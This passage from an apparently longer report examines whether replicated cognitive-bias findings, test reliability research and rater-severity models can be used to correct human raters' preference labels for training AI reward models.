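Several of the effects that replicated resemble elicitation effects that could arise in a rating task. People were more likely to say that speeches against democracy should not be "allowed" than to say that they should be "forbidden" (average d = 1.96). They also reported watching more television when the answer options covered longer viewing times (d = 0.49). A developer who writes rating instructions has good reason to take such effects seriously, even without knowing how large they would be for chatbot answers.

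Differences between effects accounted for about three quarters of the variation in effect size, and differences between samples of participants for less than 1%. That is encouraging for a developer whose raters aren't psychology students, at least if the raters do the same task as the participants.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a larger project, found less support for published findings. It repeated 28 of them with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, and fifteen produced a significant effect in the original direction. The median effect size was 0.60 in the original studies but 0.15 in the replications. Again, the samples and settings made little difference. A developer who took the size of a bias from the original paper would therefore often correct far too much, and for some effects there would be nothing to correct.

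Framing is one of the safer biases to expect in another task. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* compares several sources, including a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries, and puts the effect in the disease problem at about 0.60. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* reports a slightly larger effect of 0.69. The researchers correctly predicted an increase over Many Labs but didn't forecast its size.

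The findings behind prospect theory have also largely replicated. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the theory in 1979 to explain why people's choices between risky options depart from the standard economic account. In the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses and give small probabilities too much weight. Ruggeri et al. (2020) put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and sums of money. The results replicated for 94% of the questions, as did 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions that support the theory. Most effects (77%) were again smaller than in the original. Replication rates ranged from 69% to 94% across countries and from 15% to 100% across questions, so replication varied more by question than by country.

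Individual textbook examples can still fail to replicate. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* repeated a problem in which people supposedly travel 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 purchase but not on a $125 one. Only 11% would make the trip for the cheaper item and 7% for the more expensive one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Since so few people would go in either case, there was little room for a difference. In the same study, as the classic account predicts, 90% of people would buy a theatre ticket after losing $10 in cash, but only 77% would replace a lost ticket.

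Even if a framing effect were perfectly repeatable, a developer would not know from it how to correct an answer. Moving from 36% to 64% is a shift of about 1.2 points in the units of a reward model (with β = 1), more than twice the half-point lead that the long response had in the earlier example. But that shift is the difference between the answers to two wordings, and neither wording is neutral. The true preference could match either answer, lie between them or not exist.

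### Changing the wording or the subject

The anchoring results came from using the same procedure on four topics. The effect always had the same direction, but it was twice as large for births as for the distance to New York. If the overrating of length varied that much between topics, it could easily range from 0.4 to 0.8 points. The long response, which leads by half a point, would then deserve to be ahead on some topics but not on others.

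Ruggeri et al. found that even small changes to a question can affect whether a bias appears. The reflection effect is the tendency to avoid risk when choosing between gains but to accept it when choosing between losses. It replicated in 84% of countries with one pair of questions, in 63% with another and in only 16% with a third. The pairs differed mainly in the sums of money and probabilities involved. With the third pair, people were close to evenly split over both the gains and the losses, so there was hardly any preference to reverse.

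Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, rewrote 13 standard bias tasks as business decisions, with two versions of each. For instance, a common test of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance events must even out, involves a woman who has just won three times on a slot machine. In the rewritten version, a broker whose deals succeed 60% of the time has just had nine failures, and the participant must give the chance that the tenth deal succeeds. Every task had one correct answer and three that fit the bias, so someone who guessed would be right 25% of the time.

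The study had 1,279 participants, mostly Hungarian students, each of whom took only one version of the survey. The share of correct answers differed significantly between the versions for eight of the 13 biases. On anchoring, 49% of people answered correctly in the first version and 76% in the second. On the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, the figures were 32% and 8%. People did slightly better than guessing in the first version, but the bias pushed them far below the guessing rate in the second.

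Aczel and colleagues assigned participants to versions by what they call "arbitrary sampling", which may not have been random. Still, it is unlikely that one group reasoned better overall. The two groups had similar scores on a standard test of resisting an obvious but wrong answer, and the group that did better on anchoring did worse on the conjunction fallacy.

A more serious worry was that rewriting the tasks had spoiled them, so the team ran a second study with published versions, which other researchers had used interchangeably. They randomly assigned 527 English speakers from a crowdworking website to one of three surveys, each with a different version of the same seven tasks.

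| Share of correct answers | First study, two versions | Second study, three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy | 32%, 8% | 34%, 10%, 25% |
| Sunk costs | 26%, 36% | 62%, 75%, 30% |
| Neglect of base rates (how common something is) | 41%, 36% | 39%, 46%, 59% |
| Neglect of sample size | 15%, 14% | 28%, 17%, 82% |
| Gambler's fallacy | 35%, 31% | 86%, 89%, 93% |

*Selected results from Aczel and colleagues. A higher share means less bias.*

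Only the gambler's fallacy gave similar results in all three surveys. On questions testing neglect of sample size, 17% of people answered one version correctly and 82% another. Someone who had seen only the hard version would conclude that the majority can't be trusted with questions about sample size, and would then throw out mostly correct answers to the easy version.

Agreement between versions can also mislead, because versions that agree in one study may give a very different result in another. About a third of people answered correctly on each of the two versions of the gambler's fallacy in the first study, compared with around 90% on each of the three versions in the second. The studies differed in participants, language, time limits and answer options, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these.

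Aczel and colleagues offer several possible reasons for such differences. Participants may read a question differently from the person who wrote it, or use a different strategy when the subject is familiar. Different wording can also change which answer is correct. A name like "anchoring" or "framing" may also cover several mental processes that happen to produce similar errors. If so, there may be no single quantity that applies across tasks.

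The conjunction fallacy could plausibly explain why raters like detailed answers, because extra detail can make a story more convincing while adding claims that could be false. But the psychology experiments give five different error rates for the fallacy, and none comes from a comparison of two chatbot answers. A developer would therefore have to measure how detail affects the raters themselves, and attributing the effect to the conjunction fallacy would then add little.

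Framing effects could be weaker in raters who compare hundreds of responses than in most framing experiments, where each person sees one version of a question. Aczel and colleagues cite evidence that these effects are much weaker when the same person sees both versions, because people try to be consistent. Raters might also try to be consistent if they notice that cases are similar.

### Predicting choices in unseen problems

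Researchers have tried to build models that predict people's choices in new problems, rather than carrying over one bias at a time. Most of this work uses gambles, because a few payoffs and probabilities describe each option completely. In *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning*, Noti, Levi and colleagues (2016) describe an entry to a 2015 competition for a single model that could reproduce 14 classic choice biases and predict new choices. They gave standard machine-learning programs features drawn from psychological theories, and their preliminary results improved.

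A later tournament also favoured a mixture of psychology and machine learning. But according to *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019), the most useful theories for prediction were based on how people and animals learn, and had little in common with the mainstream theories built around departures from rational choice. This is a problem for the proposal to start from a catalogue of biases, because a list of departures from a norm may predict people's next choices poorly.

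Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected online choices for 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They trained a series of models on about 9,000 of these pairs and tested them on the remaining 1,000 or so. One measure was how often a model correctly predicted which gamble most people chose.

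A model based on expected utility, in which people value money subjectively but take probabilities at face value, predicted the majority's choice on 81.4% of problems. Prospect theory, in which people can also distort probabilities, reached 82.3%, and a neural network that could use any information about the two gambles reached 84.8%. The improvement is real but small on this measure, which ignores the size of the majority. The network's main advantage was that the value of one gamble could depend on what the other offered. If this happens even in a choice between two simple gambles, the error associated with a feature of a response may also depend on the alternative response.

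People in the study showed the classic bias of overweighting small probabilities, but much less strongly than in typical applications of prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to their wider range of problems, since earlier influential papers had relied on a few dozen. If researchers often pick problems that display a bias clearly, the bias will tend to be smaller on average across ordinary problems. The study's best interpretable model used strong overweighting for some kinds of gamble and weak overweighting for others, depending on features such as the number of possible losses.

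The test problems were new, but they had the same format as the training problems and came from the same pool. Peterson and colleagues also found similar results on 1,000 further problems with new participants, which shows that the models hadn't just learned the choices of one group of people, but not that they would work on another kind of decision.

#### When the new dataset comes from somewhere else

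A later reanalysis tested transfer between slightly less similar datasets. One was choices13k, which contains the online choices, and the other came from the 2015 competition, in which 446 people took part in laboratories at two Israeli universities. Both contain choices between two gambles in a common format. A neural network fitted to the laboratory data predicted the share of people choosing each gamble with a typical error of about 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems and about 17 points on the online data. Networks fitted to the online data also did worse on the laboratory choices than on online test problems, although they were trained on far more problems.

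The online choices were closer to an even split than the laboratory choices. The difference was clearest on problems where one gamble was plainly better, offering at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff. On nearly all such problems, between 84% and 100% of laboratory participants chose the better gamble, compared with 62% to 97% of online participants. A network trained on the online data will therefore predict that many people pick an obviously worse gamble, even in a setting where few do.

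Much of the gap looks like random error. The researchers modified the laboratory network by assuming that about 28% of online participants guessed and multiplying everyone else's log-odds by 0.62, which is the same as lowering the rationality parameter β from 1 to 0.62. These changes turn a 95% majority in the laboratory into one of about 76% online. The changes also reduced the typical error on the online data from about 16 to 12 points.

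So a model can reproduce carelessness in one group of participants as if it were a general feature of human choice. This result is consistent with Many Labs, which found little difference between online and laboratory samples, because Many Labs measured the average effect of a single change to a question. Predicting the exact share of people who choose each option is a stricter test, and correcting labels requires that level of accuracy. Most raters resemble the online participants more than the laboratory ones. The online data aren't necessarily worse evidence, because laboratory participants also fail attention checks.

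Researchers have since extended the same approach from gambles to simple games. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, trained a neural network on over 90,000 decisions from more than 2,400 computer-generated two-player games. The network predicted choices better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour. Players in these games still pick from a small table of payoffs, so its success is weak evidence about open-ended text.

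#### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to cover many kinds of task with one model. They built Centaur by further training a language model on records of people's choices in psychology experiments. If such a model worked well enough, a developer might give it a description of a rating task and use it to predict the mistakes people would make.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines one of Centaur's successes, on the two-step task. Participants make a first choice that usually leads to one of two situations, then a second choice that may earn a reward. The better strategy takes into account which situation each first choice tends to lead to. A simpler one repeats a first choice that was followed by a reward, even if that choice rarely leads to the situation where the reward was earned. Some people mostly use the better strategy, some the simpler one, and others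 a mixture. When Centaur played the task without a human record to follow, it produced a similar spread of strategies.

That is an impressive result for modelling human error, because Centaur reproduced a pattern of suboptimal behaviour and not just the average choice. Its predictions of individual choices were less impressive. Its average loss was 0.51, on the same −ln(probability) measure used to train a reward model, which corresponds to giving people's actual choices a probability of about 60%. Guessing between two options would give 50%, and no model could come close to 100% because human choices are partly random. The comparison also used new participants but not a new task, so success in the two-step task is not evidence about a different one.

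Critics have mostly attacked the claim that Centaur models cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing a mechanism for it, and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not a human mind produced the data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* notes that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for the planning that the better strategy in the two-step task requires.

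Knowing why raters make an error gives some reason to expect the same error in an untested task. For example, if people overrate confident text because they check it less carefully, the error should shrink in short answers that are easy to check. A correction arguably needs only accurate predictions, not an explanation of the error, but without an explanation, the only evidence that a model works on a new task is a test on that task.

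Correcting raters' errors also requires knowing the difference between what they chose and what they should have chosen. A reward model already predicts which response raters will choose, errors included, and a better model of human choice would make that prediction more accurate without identifying the errors. When people choose between gambles, researchers can at least identify options that are plainly worse, but most pairs of chatbot answers have no such option.

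### From gambles to long answers

A short list of numbers can describe a pair of gambles, so researchers can check whether a new problem resembles the ones a model learned from. Two long answers might differ in accuracy, tone, structure, relevance and many other ways, and the same feature can help one answer and hurt another, as firm opinions did in the feedback data. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how similar two questions are, so it is hard to judge when a bias estimated on one should apply to the other.

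In the Many Labs task closest to judging text, people rated how much they agreed with a one-sentence quotation. They agreed more when they believed it came from George Washington than when they believed it came from Osama bin Laden. The average effect was modest (0.32) and stronger in American samples. Rating agreement with one sentence is still a different task from judging the quality of several paragraphs.

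Wu's experiment tested choice blindness in people rating AI responses. Participants objected to few of the swapped choices, much as in the original experiment with photographs. This suggests that choice blindness can carry over from faces to text when a researcher copies the procedure closely. But Wu did not use the photograph result to predict the result for AI responses, and the experiment does not show how much to correct a label.

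Correcting for a bias in a new task requires a test on pairs whose quality researchers have established independently. They might measure, in log-odds, how much a confident tone shifts raters' choices between news summaries, then use the result to predict the shift for medical advice before any rater sees the new pairs. If they predicted a shift of 0.8 and measured 0.7, the prediction would be useful. If they measured 0.2, the developer would do better to leave many of the labels uncorrected.

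## Whether the same people stay biased

Very different panels of raters can have the same average bias. If raters overrate longer responses by 1.5 points on average, each may overrate them by about that much, or half may overrate them by 3 points while the rest ignore length. In the second case, subtracting 1.5 points from every rater's score for the longer response would correct half the raters too little and make the others' scores 1.5 points too low. A separate correction for each rater could avoid this, but only if the same people stay biased. A developer who measured the bias with a short test at hiring would also need it to carry over to the job.

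Psychologists use several kinds of correlation to check for lasting differences between people. Internal consistency is the agreement between questions within one test, which a researcher can check by splitting the questions into two halves and seeing whether the people who look most biased on one half also look most biased on the other. Test–retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. Correlations between biases show whether, for example, the people most affected by anchoring are also the most overconfident. A rater could be consistent within one afternoon and have a different bias a month later, so high internal consistency doesn't establish that a correction for the rater's bias will last.

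### Strong effects that rank people poorly

An effect can appear in every experiment and still be a poor way to tell people apart. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) trace confusion about this to two meanings of "reliable". Experimenters call an effect reliable if it nearly always replicates, while researchers who study individual differences call a measure reliable if it ranks people in the same order each time. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of a printed word, and they are slower when the word "red" is printed in blue. One large replication project found this effect in every attempt. But Krajcsi (2026) points out in *Reliability and statistical power* that when researchers measure the same people twice, the two sets of scores often correlate weakly.

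The reason lies in the definition of reliability:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

True variance is how much people really differ, and error variance is the noise in measuring each person. Experimenters prefer effects that are about the same size in everyone because they are easy to detect in a small sample. Such effects have little true variance, which lowers their reliability.

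Suppose a confident tone adds 10 points, on average, to raters' scores on a 100-point scale. The true effect varies between raters with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a test measures each rater's effect with a standard error of 4 points. The test's reliability is 4 / (4 + 16), or 0.20. The average effect is easy to detect because it is more than twice the standard deviation of the measured effects, but the ranking of raters mostly reflects measurement error.

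Correcting each rater by their own measured effect would then leave a typical error of 4 points per rater, whereas subtracting 10 points from everyone would leave only 2. The best compromise starts from the group average and moves a fifth of the way towards the individual's measurement, because the reliability is one fifth. That leaves an error of about 1.8 points, an improvement that hardly justifies testing everyone.

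Individual biases can also cancel out in the group average. If half of the raters add 6 points for a confident tone and half subtract 6, the average effect is zero, and an experiment on the group would show nothing to correct. With the same measurement error of 4 points, reliability would be 36 / (36 + 16), or 0.69, and correcting each rater individually would be well worthwhile.

A test's reliability depends on the group of people who take it. Krajcsi notes that the same test can be less reliable among university students than among people of the same age with any level of education, because students are more alike. Raters who have all passed the same hiring test may also be more alike than the public, so a test that ranks members of the public well may not work as well for ranking raters.

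*Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes versions of the Stroop task and similar tasks redesigned to encourage people to process the conflicting information. Some of these versions gave reliable estimates for individuals in under 100 trials per task. But comparing long answers is much slower than naming colours, so a hundred comparisons could take days rather than a few minutes.

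### How reliably tests measure a person's bias

Many classic experiments give each person only one version of a question, which reveals the average effect of the wording but not its effect on any one person. To measure one person's bias, researchers have to question that person under both conditions. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, describes how to do this for anchoring. A person first estimates, for example, the number of babies born in France each day. The computer multiplies this estimate by a preset number to produce an anchor. The person then says whether the true number is higher or lower than the anchor and makes a second estimate. Someone who starts at 2,000, sees 3,000 and moves to 2,400 has moved 40% of the way to the anchor. A person's score is the average of these percentages over a dozen such questions.

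How reliably a test measures bias depends heavily on the number of questions. Berthet reviews studies that gave people one question for each of many biases and combined the results. In one, the average over 15 tasks had an internal consistency of 0.48, and in two surveys of 13 tasks by Aczel and colleagues the figures were 0.37 and 0.23. The usual standard is 0.70. A hiring quiz with one question per bias would therefore be a poor guide to which applicants are more biased overall, let alone to how much any of them overrates confident text.

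Tests with several questions per bias are more reliable. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) collects tests of 41 biases from 108 studies with 58,808 participants. Where the studies reported internal consistency, it was usually above 0.70. However, only 14 of the 78 studies that used tests with several questions reported it, and Berthet and de Gardelle warn that publication bias may have inflated the figures.

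Only two of the studies tested the same people again later.

| Bias | Internal consistency, range across samples | Test–retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a decision by its outcome | 0.65 to 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Confirmation bias (choosing questions to ask an interviewee) | 0.64 to 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Anchoring | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Sunk costs | 0.03 to 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Overconfidence | 0.55 to 0.94 | 0.47, 0.54 |
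| Availability (judging frequency by ease of recall) | 0.67 to 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Framing | 0.17 to 0.85 | 0.45, 0.58 |

*All the biases with a test–retest figure in the inventory by Berthet and de Gardelle.*

The framing row illustrates the paradox. The disease problem produced much the same average effect across samples in the Many Labs project, yet in several studies researchers could barely tell which individuals were most susceptible to framing. Other studies did better, reaching 0.74 or more. Berthet describes one team that improved its framing test by adding questions and replacing the choice between two options with a six-point scale, which records how strongly someone leans. Training a reward model on binary labels discards this information, so a developer who wants to estimate individual biases should keep the raters' original five-point or eight-point answers.

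Most of the test–retest correlations are around 0.5 or 0.6. At a correlation of 0.5, one score accounts for 25% of the variance in the other (the correlation squared). If a rater's measured framing effect is well above average on one test, the best guess is that it will be about half as far above average on the next.

Crowdworkers' scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test are much more stable, but the test measures something else. It consists of short maths problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. *Performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test is stable across time* (Stagnaro, Pennycook and Rand, 2018) covers 3,302 people on Amazon's crowdworking site who had taken the test at least twice, typically about seven months apart. Their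 first and last scores had a correlation of 0.81. The correlation was still 0.76 among the quarter with the longest gaps, which averaged nearly three years.

Crowdworkers can have lasting habits of thought that a three-question test can detect. However, the test may not identify the raters who need correcting, because its connection to particular biases appears to be weak.

### Whether one bias predicts another

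*Individual differences in cognitive biases* (Teovanovic, Knezevic and Stankov, 2015) reports the results of testing 243 undergraduates for seven biases, including anchoring, overconfidence, the sunk cost effect and base rate neglect. Internal consistency was above 0.70 for every test except the one for hindsight bias. But the correlations between biases were below 0.20, and their correlations with intelligence and the Cognitive Reflection Test were below 0.25. Each test therefore seems to measure something real that the other tests mostly don't measure.

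A correlation of 0.20 means that one bias explains 4% of the variance in the other. Some of the weakness could come from noise in the tests, which lowers the observed correlation even when the underlying traits are strongly correlated. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With both reliabilities at 0.70, this gives 0.20 / 0.70, or about 0.29, which explains 8% of the variance. Knowing one bias perfectly would then reduce the typical error in predicting the other by only about 4%. These figures are on the high side, since 0.20 was an upper limit for the correlations and 0.70 a lower limit for most of the reliabilities.

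Erceg, Galić and Bubić, in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, similarly conclude from two further studies that the tasks have "very little in common". A single factor, meaning one underlying trait that influences all the tasks, described their data best, but it explained only a modest part of the differences between people. Numeracy and actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, accounted for much of what the tasks shared.

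Results depend on the tasks researchers include. Grimm and Richter (2024) gave 299 people four tests and found a general factor of rational thinking and factors specific to each test. One test measured cognitive reflection, and the others involved logical reasoning or comparing ratios. The questions in all four have correct answers that people can reach by thinking a little longer, so a common factor is less surprising there than among biases as different as anchoring and sunk costs. Overrating a confident tone may be less like failing these tests, because a rater can think longer and still not know whether a claim is true.

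This makes a general "bias score" for each rater unattractive to a developer, because a rater who resists anchoring may still overrate confident prose. The developer would have to measure each relevant bias separately, preferably in the rating task itself.

### Stability over three years

The most optimistic evidence comes from *Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable*, in which the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2020) tested 845 American adults in 2014 and again in 2017 on 25 biases, such as loss aversion, overconfidence and the gambler's fallacy. The participants came from a panel designed to represent the country, whereas most of the studies above relied on students.

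The group's overall rate of bias hardly changed. On average, 43% of people showed a given bias in 2014 and 42% in 2017, and the typical change for a single bias was two percentage points. This is reassuring for a developer who corrects only for the group average, at least while the task stays the same.

Individuals were less predictable. On average, 73% of people had the same status, biased or unbiased, both times. Some of these matches would occur by chance. If 43% of people show a bias in each round, and who shows it is random, 51% will have the same status both times. For a bias that 90% of people show, the figure is 82%. Stango and Zinman also ranked people by how strongly they showed each bias. The correlation between a person's ranks in the two rounds averaged 0.33 and ranged from 0.02 to 0.59 for different biases. On average, a person's rank in 2014 explained about 11% of the variance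 in 2017 ranks.

Stango and Zinman attribute the low correlations mainly to measurement error. When they adjusted for it, the average correlation rose to about 0.80.

#### What the adjustment assumes

If the measurements in both rounds are equally noisy, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the reliability. If the true correlation is 0.80 and the observed one 0.33, the reliability must be about 0.41, so more than half of the variance in the scores would be noise. However, it is difficult to estimate the amount of noise without knowing the true correlation.

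Stango and Zinman do this with a method called instrumental variables. To estimate the stability of overconfidence, for example, they first predict a person's overconfidence in one round from the other biases that person showed in the same round. A lucky guess on the overconfidence test doesn't affect this prediction, so the prediction should contain less noise than the test score. They then check how well the prediction tracks the person's overconfidence in the other round.

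The method requires that errors on one test are unrelated to errors on the others, and that errors in 2014 are unrelated to errors in 2017. Someone distracted throughout the 2014 survey would break the first condition, but this would tend to make biases look less stable than they are. Someone who misread the same question in the same way both times would break the second and make the bias look more stable. Stango and Zinman argue that the most likely of these problems lower the estimate. Restricting the sample to people who seemed to put more effort into the survey made little difference to the unadjusted correlations.

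A further assumption, which is harder to check, is that the part of overconfidence that goes along with other biases is as stable as the rest. The prediction contains only the shared part, so the figure of 0.80 applies to the whole bias only if this assumption holds. If poor numeracy contributes to several biases, and numeracy barely changes in three years, the shared part will look very stable even if the rest of a person's overconfidence comes and goes. Since the correlations between biases are small, most of each bias may belong to the part that the method does not measure.

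#### How far the studies disagree

In a companion paper, Stango and Zinman (2020), in *We are all Behavioral, More or Less*, report that biases are positively correlated with one another once they account for measurement error. This seems to contradict the studies that found little in common, but the numbers are close. The average correlation between 17 biases was 0.13 after the adjustment, which explains under 2% of the variance. Within groups of related biases, such as different forms of overconfidence, it was 0.25, or about 6%. (Here the adjustment uses a person's score on the same bias in the other round, so it relies on errors being independent over three years.)

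The papers differ mainly in how they test the correlations between biases. Stango and Zinman test whether these are reliably above zero. They can detect weak correlations because they have a varied sample of over 800 adults and adjust for noise. Teovanovic and colleagues test whether a single trait of rationality could account for all the biases, which would require much stronger correlations. Stango and Zinman don't find a single trait either, and needed eight factors to summarise the biases together with measures of cognitive skill, personality, patience and attitudes to risk.

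The main disagreement is about stability over time, where estimates of 0.33 and 0.80 have very different implications for correcting individual raters. Both can be right, because the higher figure is an estimate of how stable the underlying bias would look if researchers could measure it perfectly. A developer has only the measured score, and a statistical adjustment for the whole group doesn't remove the noise from any one person's score. Asking more questions should reduce that noise, but by the standard formula for lengthening a test, raising a reliability of 0.41 to 0.80 takes nearly six times as many equally good questions. In an exploratory comparison of their tasks, Stango and Zinman found no evidence that those with more repetition gave more stable scores, so the gain might be smaller than the formula predicts.

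Information about the raters that is easier to collect wouldn't replace the test. Cognitive skills, personality, patience, attitudes to risk and demographics together explained only 6% of the variation in each bias on average, after adjusting for the number of predictors. Personal characteristics also failed to predict inconsistent ratings of harm.

### People who rate for a living

Professional raters make hundreds or thousands of judgements, so a developer can estimate their leanings from the work itself. Examination boards face a similar problem with markers, some of whom are stricter than others. One established approach is the many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It treats each mark as the result of several influences, or facets:

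ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ(k)

P(k) is the probability that a marker awards k marks and P(k − 1) the probability of one mark fewer. θ is the candidate's ability, δ the difficulty of the question, α the severity of the marker, and τ(k) the difficulty of getting from k − 1 marks to k. When there are only two possible marks, the model has the same form as Bradley–Terry, with severity as an extra term.

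Suppose ability minus difficulty (including τ(k)) is 1 for a particular answer. A lenient marker with severity −0.5 has log-odds of 1.5 in favour of the higher of two neighbouring marks, so chooses it over the lower one 82% of the time. A strict marker with severity +0.5 does so 62% of the time. Once the model has estimated the severities, the board can work out what each candidate would have received from an average marker.

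To tell strict markers from markers who happened to get weak candidates, an exam board needs some overlap in who marks what. Several markers might score the same scripts, or a chain of shared scripts might connect every marker to every other. Preference datasets often lack this overlap because most response pairs are different and many are judged only once.

Severity also has no natural zero. The model usually sets the average severity to zero, so each estimate describes a marker relative to colleagues. The model can therefore correct for differences between markers but not for an error they all share, such as being too generous to confident prose.

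#### Severity drift

A severity estimate can become inaccurate because markers can grow stricter or more lenient during a marking period, for example when they tire, get used to common mistakes or have just read several excellent scripts. Assessment researchers call this severity drift. A board can check for it by mixing scripts with agreed marks into a marker's queue throughout the period, instead of relying on a single test at the start.

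An outdated correction can do more damage than none. Suppose a marker starts out too strict by 0.5 points, and the board adds 0.5 to all the marker's scores. If the marker later becomes too lenient by 0.3, the scores would be off by 0.3 without any correction, but by 0.8 with the old one. The same would happen with people who rate an AI model's responses if their biases change as they get to know the model's style. A developer would therefore have to measure the biases again, and the more often they change, the fewer judgements each new estimate can draw on.

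#### From severity to preference comparisons

Adjusting for severity makes sense when raters give absolute scores, as in PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, a rater who scores every prompt 20 points higher for harm than other raters do can push borderline prompts over the threshold of 50, even if they see nothing in those prompts that the others don't.

In a preference comparison, however, severity cancels out. A strict rater thinks less of both responses, so the difference between their scores stays the same. What distorts a comparison is a personal leaning towards some feature that only one response has, or has more of. For a rater who overrates length, the Bradley–Terry model would need an extra term:

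log-odds of choosing the longer response = β × (r(longer) − r(shorter)) + b

Here b is the rater's bias towards length, which is zero if the rater gives length only its proper weight. The simplest way to estimate b is to have each rater judge pairs whose quality the developer already knows.

Because each choice is yes-or-no, the standard error of b from n such pairs is at least 2 / √n, even if the rater's β is known. Suppose raters' true leanings have a standard deviation of 0.3 log-odds around the group average.

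| Test pairs per rater | Error in estimating b | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

*Best case, with an assumed spread of 0.3 between raters.*

With 25 pairs, a rater whose measured leaning is 0.5 above the average should be treated as only 0.18 above it, since most of the gap is probably noise. Measuring one bias with a reliability of 0.70, the usual standard, takes about 100 pairs per rater. If raters differ less, with a spread of 0.1, the same 100 pairs give a reliability of only 0.20. Correcting raters individually would then help little, because the group average would already be nearly right for everyone.

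A developer therefore most needs to know how much working raters differ, which the psychology tests cannot show. Raters in Community Alignment differed so much over paragraphs versus lists that individual leanings may be large enough to measure there. But a rater who always prefers lists may simply find them easier to use, and high reliability would not distinguish such a taste from a bias. It would show only that the preference is a lasting trait of the rater.

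## When a departure from a norm is an error

Calling a lasting preference a bias requires a norm, and psychologists disagree about how often their experiments have used the right one. Gerd Gigerenzer argues in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018) that researchers tend to see systematic biases where people have made only random errors, or no verifiable error. He accepts that people make mistakes, but objects that psychologists often borrow a rule from logic or statistics without checking that it fits the problem, then treat departures from the rule as flaws in human thinking.

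If he is right, a developer who corrects labels for a bias from the catalogue could replace good judgements with bad ones, even if the bias replicates perfectly.

### Small samples

Most people think a fair coin is more likely to produce two heads and then a tail (HHT) than three heads in a row (HHH). Kahneman and Tversky treated such intuitions as a fallacy, because every sequence of three tosses has probability 1/8. They thought people wrongly expect even a small sample to look like the long run, with a balance of heads and tails.

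Gigerenzer, drawing on work by Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren, asks a slightly different question: which string is more likely to appear somewhere in four coin tosses? The 16 possible sequences are all equally likely.

| String | Sequences of four tosses that contain it | Chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | HHHH, HHHT, THHH | 3/16, or 19% |
| HHT | HHHT, HHTH, HHTT, THHT | 4/16, or 25% |

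So HHT is more likely to turn up, because HHH can overlap with itself. The sequence HHHH contains HHH twice, in tosses 1 to 3 and 2 to 4, whereas two copies of HHT cannot overlap. Each string appears four times across all 16 sequences, but the four appearances of HHH occur in only three sequences. The gap can be large in longer runs. In 20 tosses, HHHH has about a 50% chance of turning up at least once and HHHT about 75%.

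The popular intuition is therefore correct whenever the observed run is finite and longer than the string. Gigerenzer calls it ecologically rational because people normally experience chance in such runs. He doesn't defend the gambler's fallacy, since a tail is no more likely than a head after three heads. If an experimenter asks about exactly three tosses, HHT is the wrong answer because the two strings are equally likely.

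The arithmetic is sound, but it may not explain why people prefer HHT. *Perceptions of randomness in binary sequences* (Reimers, Donkin and Le Pelley, 2018) compared people's judgements with the actual chances of strings turning up in a longer run. The judgements followed how typically random a string looked more closely than its actual chance, which favours Kahneman and Tversky's explanation. Another experiment gave some support to the idea that people learn from limited experience. Everyone saw the same 200 random outcomes, divided into chunks of 100, 10 or 5, and chunk length affected which sequences people later treated as random.

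#### The hot hand

In a study of basketball, the researchers themselves used the wrong norm. Players and coaches believe in the hot hand, a spell in which a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky studied 26 players who took 100 shots each. They reasoned that without a hot hand, hits and misses should be equally common after three hits. They found this pattern for all but one player and concluded that the hot hand was an illusion.

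The expected share of hits after a streak is below one half, even for a player who scores on half of all shots and has no hot hand. In a record of four shots, six of the 16 sequences contain two hits in a row with another shot after them. With H now standing for a hit and T for a miss, the share of hits among those next shots is 1 in HHHH, 1/2 in HHHT, 0 in HHTH, 0 in HHTT, 1 in THHH and 0 in THHT. The average is 2.5/6, or 0.42. A player who scores half the time after a streak therefore does better than chance. The shortfall is smaller in a record of 100 shots, but it still matters. Gigerenzer reports that when Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo reanalysed the original data with the right baseline, a streak raised the players' success by 11 percentage points.

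Psychologists had cited the coaches' refusal to accept the 1985 result as further evidence of how persistent the illusion was. A developer who marks raters against an answer key could make the same mistake. If experienced raters keep disagreeing with the key in the same direction, the key may be wrong.

### Random error that looks systematic

In a 1978 study, 39 students estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes, such as botulism, tornadoes and strokes. On average, they overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. The researchers suggested that public discussion of a rare danger makes it easier to remember, so it seems more common.

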